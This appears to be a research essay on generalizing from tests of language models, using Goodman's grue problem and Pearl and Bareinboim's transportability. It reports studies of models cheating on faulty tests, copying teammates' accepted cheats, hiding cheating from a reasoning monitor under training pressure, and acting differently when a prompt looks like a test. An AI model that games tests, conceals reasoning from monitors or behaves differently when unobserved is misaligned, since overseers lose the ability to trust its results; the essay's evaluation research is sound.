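The judgments about distance for the recipes, the bird names and the requested code are informal, because Li and colleagues didn't measure those cases. An average rate of misalignment also hides much of what the persona account is supposed to explain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of bad behavior in models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave badly in very different ways. A malicious character and a careless one should differ in the kinds of bad behavior they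 show.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, came close to the experiment we would want. They generated answers to the same questions from an evil character, a flattering one and one that invents facts. Models fine-tuned on each set of answers showed the corresponding trait on other subjects too. Training on the evil answers also caused far more misalignment than training on merely incorrect advice. Since all three characters answered the same questions, distance can't explain why the models differed. But the evil answers were openly malicious, so the models may simply have learned to write that way without inferring what kind of character would.

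A better test would keep the mistakes the same and change only the evidence about who is making them. Researchers could take 1,000 medical questions, write one wrong answer to each, and make two versions of the set. A few added words would suggest in one version that the assistant lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, and in the other that it knows the right answer and is hiding it. Writing each version both as conversation and as code would give four datasets, each used to fine-tune a separate model.

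Before training, they would measure the distance from each dataset's prompts to several hundred test prompts, at a layer chosen in earlier work, and have a judge rate how much each test prompt allows a harmful answer. If the persona account is right, the assistant that hides the truth should become deceptive on other subjects, and the assistant that lacks the knowledge to answer should become merely unreliable, in both formats. If the effect depends on distance instead, changing the format should change which test prompts are affected, and the hint about motive should make little difference.

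The bird names would allow an easier test that needs no harmful data. Someone could fine-tune a model on the old bird names, then ask it only questions whose answers have changed since 1880. Some questions should be close to the bird questions in the original model's activations, and others far away. A question about a local marsh might be close. One about the quickest way to get a message to London might be far, and a model playing someone from 1880 should answer it by recommending a telegram.

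## When does an observed regularity support a prediction about an unseen case?

Suppose somebody predicts that the model trained on old bird names will recommend a telegram for getting a message to London. Its known answers fit the pattern "it answers as if it were 1880", which implies a telegram. But they fit equally well with "it answers as if it were 1880 when asked for facts, and as if it were today when asked for advice", which implies a text message. Any set of answers fits many patterns that imply different answers to the next question, so a good fit alone doesn't make a prediction reasonable.

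### Green, grue and honest

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this problem famous with an example about emeralds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains. A gemologist has examined many emeralds before a certain time t, and all of them were green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that meets one of these conditions:

- somebody examines it before t, and it is green
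- nobody examines it before t, and it is blue

An object is "grue" if it is first examined before some time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined before t has been green, so every one has also been grue. If all emeralds are green, the next one examined after t will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. The observations support both generalizations equally, and we could invent endless other words like "grue" that lead to other predictions.

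Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" to "grue" because "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have relied on it in many more past predictions. Rudolf Carnap suggested excluding words like "grue" from predictions because their definitions mention a particular time. But whether a definition mentions a time depends on which words we start with. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which means blue if examined before t and green otherwise, would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise".

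Suppose a tester asks a language model 1,000 questions that it might have reason to answer dishonestly, and it answers them all honestly. If every prompt looked like a test, the results fit at least two generalizations. One is that the model answers honestly, and another is that it answers honestly when a prompt looks like a test but often lies when it doesn't.

This rival is harder to dismiss than "grue" because "looks like a test" doesn't mention any particular time or place, so Carnap's complaint doesn't apply. Appealing to entrenchment doesn't help much either, because people have long predicted, correctly, that drivers will slow down near speed cameras. There is tentative evidence of such a pattern in a language model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that one model cheated much less on a task when the prompt described the task as part of a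 benchmark. But the rival is easier to test than "grue", because a tester can write prompts today that don't look like tests, without having to wait as we would to examine emeralds after t.

### Assumptions instead of warnings

Researchers often end a paper by warning that its results may not generalize. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain that the literature on generalizing results consists mostly of such "threats". Researchers look prudent when they mention threats but invite criticism when they state the assumptions under which a result would carry over. Pearl and Bareinboim think researchers should state these "licensing assumptions" anyway.

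For a language model, a prediction about a new case is on fairly firm ground if all of these are true:

- The new case lies within the range of cases sampled.
- The regularity has survived interventions on the features that will differ.
- The model, its training and its instructions are the same as in the tests.
- Researchers have tried rival hypotheses that predict something else.

A prediction can come true even when some of these are false, and it can fail when they all seem true. They are useful because a researcher can check each one, unlike a general warning.

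### How much does a clean record show?

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 3,000 questions drawn at random from those asked on its adult wards, and the model makes no dangerous mistakes. If the model fails on each question with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it gets through n questions without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 0.1% and n at 3,000, this comes to about 5%. A higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely, so 0.1% is called the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of this bound. The hospital can be fairly confident that the model will average no more than about 10 dangerous mistakes per 10,000 questions of this kind.

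But suppose 5% of the questions in real use will be about children. The tests put no limit on how often the model fails on those, so in the worst case it fails on all of them:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%.

That is about 510 mistakes per 10,000 questions. Another 27,000 questions from the adult wards would lower the bound only to 5.0%, while 300 questions about children would lower it below 0.15% if the model answered them all correctly. The worst case is very pessimistic, but to justify a lower number without testing any questions about children, the hospital has to assume something about them, such as that they are no harder than questions about adults. Such assumptions can be wrong. When Zhou and colleagues predicted models' successes from the demands of each question, their predictions were noticeably less accurate on benchmarks they had withheld.

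The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the hospital asked 30 questions 100 times each, and the model always answered a given question the same way, the hospital would have only 30 independent results and the upper bound would be about 9.5%. Varying the questions can also reveal inconsistencies that repeating them does not. In the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which compares models' survey answers with people's, a model called Scout gave the same answer to a repeated question about 93% of the time, but contradicted itself about 21% of the time on pairs of opposing personality statements.

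*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts were grouped into families of four similar ones. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and similar prompts. With several chances, these five models succeeded at least once in every family, so most of their failures seem to be lapses on tasks they can do.

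Some of this drop comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, will be right four times in a row about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the models have a further defect, but it matters more to anyone who wants to run a model many times without checking its work.

Neither figure measures how often these models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so their prompts probably contain more traps than everyday use does. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A developer who tested only text would have seen far fewer failures and might have expected the models to do equally well with pictures.

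### When the new cases come from somewhere else

If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we expect other pieces to conduct it too, but if every man in a room is a third son, we don't expect the next man who enters to be one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodman called statements like the one about copper "lawlike" because their instances confirm them and they also apply to cases that might have occurred. An interventionist would call the copper regularity invariant because it still holds when we change which piece we test, whereas the one about third sons can fail when someone else enters the room.

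Many regularities hold under some changes but not others. Pearl and Bareinboim show how to work out whether a causal effect found in one population can be carried over to another, a property they call transportability. In their example, we have run a randomized trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and want to apply the results to New York, where people are older on average. We can draw this as a diagram with an arrow from treatment to outcome and arrows from age to both, because older people seek treatment more often and also respond differently. We then add a square labeled S, which stands for whatever makes the two cities different, and draw an arrow from S to age.

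The missing arrow matters most. Nothing goes from S to the outcome, which means we are assuming that people of the same age respond the same way in both cities. If so, we can take the effect at each age in Los Angeles and reweight it by the ages of New Yorkers:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z),

where y is the outcome, do(x) means that somebody sets the treatment to x, z is age, and the stars mark New York. The sum runs over all ages.

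The hospital could use the same method to test an instruction that tells the model to ask for missing details before giving advice. Suppose the instruction raises the share of safe answers by 20 percentage points for short questions but only 4 points for long ones, which already include most of the details.

| | Share of short questions | Share of long questions | Average effect of the instruction |
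|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 75% | 25% | 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 4 = 16 points |
| Real questions | 25% | 75% | 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 4 = 8 points |

The hospital should therefore expect about half the benefit it saw in the test, if the instruction helps as much with real questions as with test questions of the same length.

This may be false if length is only a sign of something else. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the trial records people's language skills instead of their age. Skills rise with age but have no effect on the outcome. The Los Angeles result applies to New York without reweighting if the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers acquire these skills younger, but not if New Yorkers are older. The data on skills can look the same in both cases, so we need to know why skills differ between the cities. Similarly, the doctors who wrote the hospital's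 test questions may have written long ones when a case was complicated, while patients may write long ones when they are frightened. The effect measured for long test questions would then poorly predict the effect for long questions from patients.

This is Goodman's problem again, because two diagrams fit the same data but give different predictions. But here an experiment can help choose between them. The hospital can write a short and a long version of one medical case and see whether length changes the effect of the instruction. It can also add signs of fear while keeping the length and medical details the same. If the hospital has no idea which features will differ, it should draw an arrow from S to every variable in the diagram, and then the experiment gives it no basis for a prediction.

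An intervention also has to change the feature that differs in the unseen case. Models' rankings of outcomes stayed much the same when researchers reworded the question, but the rankings didn't predict how well the models worked toward those outcomes. Rewording a choice gives little evidence about how a model behaves when it isn't choosing.

### When people act on a regularity

A regularity can disappear when somebody uses it to set policy, because the policy changes the conditions that produced it. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who in 1976 criticized the use of past statistics to forecast the effects of new policies. For example, unemployment had often been low when inflation was high, but a government that lets inflation rise to create jobs may not get them. The relation depended on what workers and firms expected, and once they expect higher inflation, they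 take it into account when setting wages and prices.

Pearl and Bareinboim describe a similar problem in medicine. Suppose a long trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease. Drug companies then start selling products that lower cholesterol, so people's cholesterol changes for reasons that weren't present in the trial. Pearl and Bareinboim are more optimistic than Lucas, because they prove that researchers can sometimes correct for such a change. But the researchers have to know where in the causal diagram the change took place, not just that cholesterol used to predict heart disease.

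Developers of language models often act on an observed regularity, and doing so can stop it from holding in new cases. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes earlier work by Baker and colleagues, who found that a monitor could detect cheating on programming tasks by reading the models' written reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and applied strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it. The link between suspicious reasoning and cheating had been real, and someone might have confirmed it on thousands of held-out cases. But those cases would all have come from models trained without the monitor, so they wouldn't have been good evidence about models trained against it.

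### The same model among other agents

A model's behavior can also change a great deal without retraining. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test each. Correct code failed this test, and agents could pass it only by writing code that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the faulty test.

Working alone, only 7% of the agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code that teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. These are some of the results:

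| Situation | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, after reading that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| In a team whose record showed only honest work | 4% |
| In a team whose record showed an accepted cheat | 94% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

A researcher who had tested agents only on their own might have concluded that they rarely cheat, and the results would have supported this no matter how many agents took part. Reweighting the results couldn't have corrected the prediction either, because seeing a teammate's cheat accepted made the difference, and no agent working alone had seen that.

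Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copy a cheat from the record. One is that the word "accepted" acts as permission. To test this, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only how it was labeled. Agents copied it far more often when it was labeled accepted than when it was labeled rejected or had no label. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The other explanation is that the cheat shows agents how to pass a test that correct code can't pass. This fits the finding that most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled rejected. Both explanations may be partly right. A company that wants to prevent cheating should correct the labels if agents are responding to permission, and remove the code from the record if they are learning the method from it.

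The new regularity, that agents cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, has limits too. Vaid also gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with nothing in the record. Of the agents whose first record had contained an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, where nobody labeled the code as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem in the network experiment, none of 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so a company whose agents write reports or approve payments would need to run its own experiments.

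The pattern also varied between models. It appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. By the same arithmetic as for the hospital, 84 cases without a failure put an upper bound of about 3.5% on the failure rate for problems like these. The result can't be assumed to hold for all Claude models. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

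### When a model suspects a test

Vaid's agents responded to what they could see of their teammates' work. A model may also respond to signs that somebody is testing it, so a model that answers honestly in tests may not do so in real use. In November 2026, Anthropic said that when a model suspects it is being tested, its behavior in real use is harder to predict.

We can see why with some made-up numbers. Suppose a tester gives even odds to two hypotheses. The first is that the model answers honestly 99% of the time in any setting. The second is that it does so 99% of the time when it takes a prompt for a test and 60% of the time otherwise. After 1,000 honest answers to obvious tests, the odds are still even, because both hypotheses predicted those answers equally well. Now the tester gets ten honest answers to prompts that the model takes for real use. The odds in favor of the first hypothesis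 become

(0.99 / 0.60)¹⁰ ≈ 150 to 1.

But suppose the model suspects that half of these realistic prompts are tests. The second hypothesis then predicts an honest answer 79.5% of the time, and the odds are only

(0.99 / 0.795)¹⁰ ≈ 9 to 1.

The more often a model suspects a test, the less each good answer tells us about how it behaves when it doesn't.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being evaluated. A model could recognize every test and still have perfect evaluation invariance. cheema objects that Anthropic reported how often its latest model showed signs of this awareness but gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed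 the model's behavior, or even in which direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better, or it might behave worse, for example by deleting files it would normally protect because it assumes they aren't real.

To test whether a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, researchers can vary how test-like the prompt looks while keeping the task the same. They can also compare test results with records of real use, if the developer will share them. Both methods leave some rival hypotheses untested. For example, a model might answer honestly in obvious tests and in this researcher's disguised ones, but nowhere else.

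Researchers can't test every rival generalization, so they have to decide which ones to take seriously. Nobody worries that a model lies only on prompts with a prime number of letters, because nothing we know about training would produce that pattern. But a model might well behave differently on prompts that resemble tests, since developers reward models for how they answer while being graded. Facts about a model's training can therefore help researchers choose between generalizations that fit its past behavior equally well. They may do this better than entrenchment, which depends on past predictions that were mostly about other things.

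### Don't all predictions have this problem?

One reply is that none of this is specific to language models. David Hume argued in the 18th century that we cannot guarantee that inferences from the past to the future will succeed. Goodman agreed and thought we should stop asking for such a guarantee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that we justify rules for these inferences the same way we justify the rules of logic. We accept a rule because it agrees with particular inferences that seem right, accept particular inferences because they follow the rules, and adjust both until they fit together.

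*Generalizing a Black Box Theory*, a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, suggests that nature is also a black box, which scientists prompt in different ways when they run experiments. If we trust experiments on nature, it would be odd to reject experiments on a language model just because they don't examine its internals.

This reply is right but incomplete. A doctor who waited for proof about future cases could never prescribe a drug. Still, some predictions have much better support than others, and predictions about language models face three difficulties that predictions about copper or emeralds mostly don't.

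Unlike the minerals a gemologist studies, language models can change within months. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 is dated September 1, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on November 9. Even a test of the latest version may concern an earlier state of it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published observations on the day of the 5.2 release, but they dated from September 23 and described a snapshot of the model. Anyone who relies on them has to assume that the released version behaves like the snapshot.

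Results also vary between models. In the *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, reversing the answer options in a survey question about interest in politics changed the share choosing one answer by about 10.6 percentage points for a Mistral model, but by half a point or less for three others. Expecting an effect in a new model is more reasonable when researchers have already found it in many models from different developers. Even then, the relevant sample size is the number of models, which is usually small, and models from one developer may share much of their training.

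It is much harder to establish that a new prompt lies within the range already sampled than that a new temperature does. Both have infinitely many possible values, but temperatures fall on a known scale, so copper that conducts at 40 and 60 degrees will almost certainly conduct at 50. Prompts have no such obvious scale, and a small difference between them can change behavior a lot. In Vaid's experiments, one sentence about how the system accepted code was enough to raise cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68. Distance from the training data, measured in a network's activations, is one candidate for a scale, but it is probably a weak guide to how a model will behave on any single prompt.

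**The test questions may have been in the training data.** A model may answer a question correctly because its training text included the answer, whereas an emerald's color doesn't depend on what gemologists have published. Suppose that 2,000 of the hospital's 3,000 questions were in the model's training data. Correct answers to those may not be evidence about new questions, which would leave 1,000 useful tests and raise the upper bound from 0.1% to about 0.3%. The hospital probably can't tell which 1,000 those are, and if all 3,000 were in the training data, the tests would set no useful bound.

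Writing new questions solves this problem for a while. Kelly and colleagues wrote new ones for their test and have published only about 20% of the prompts. They can use the rest to test later models, as long as no developer trains on them.
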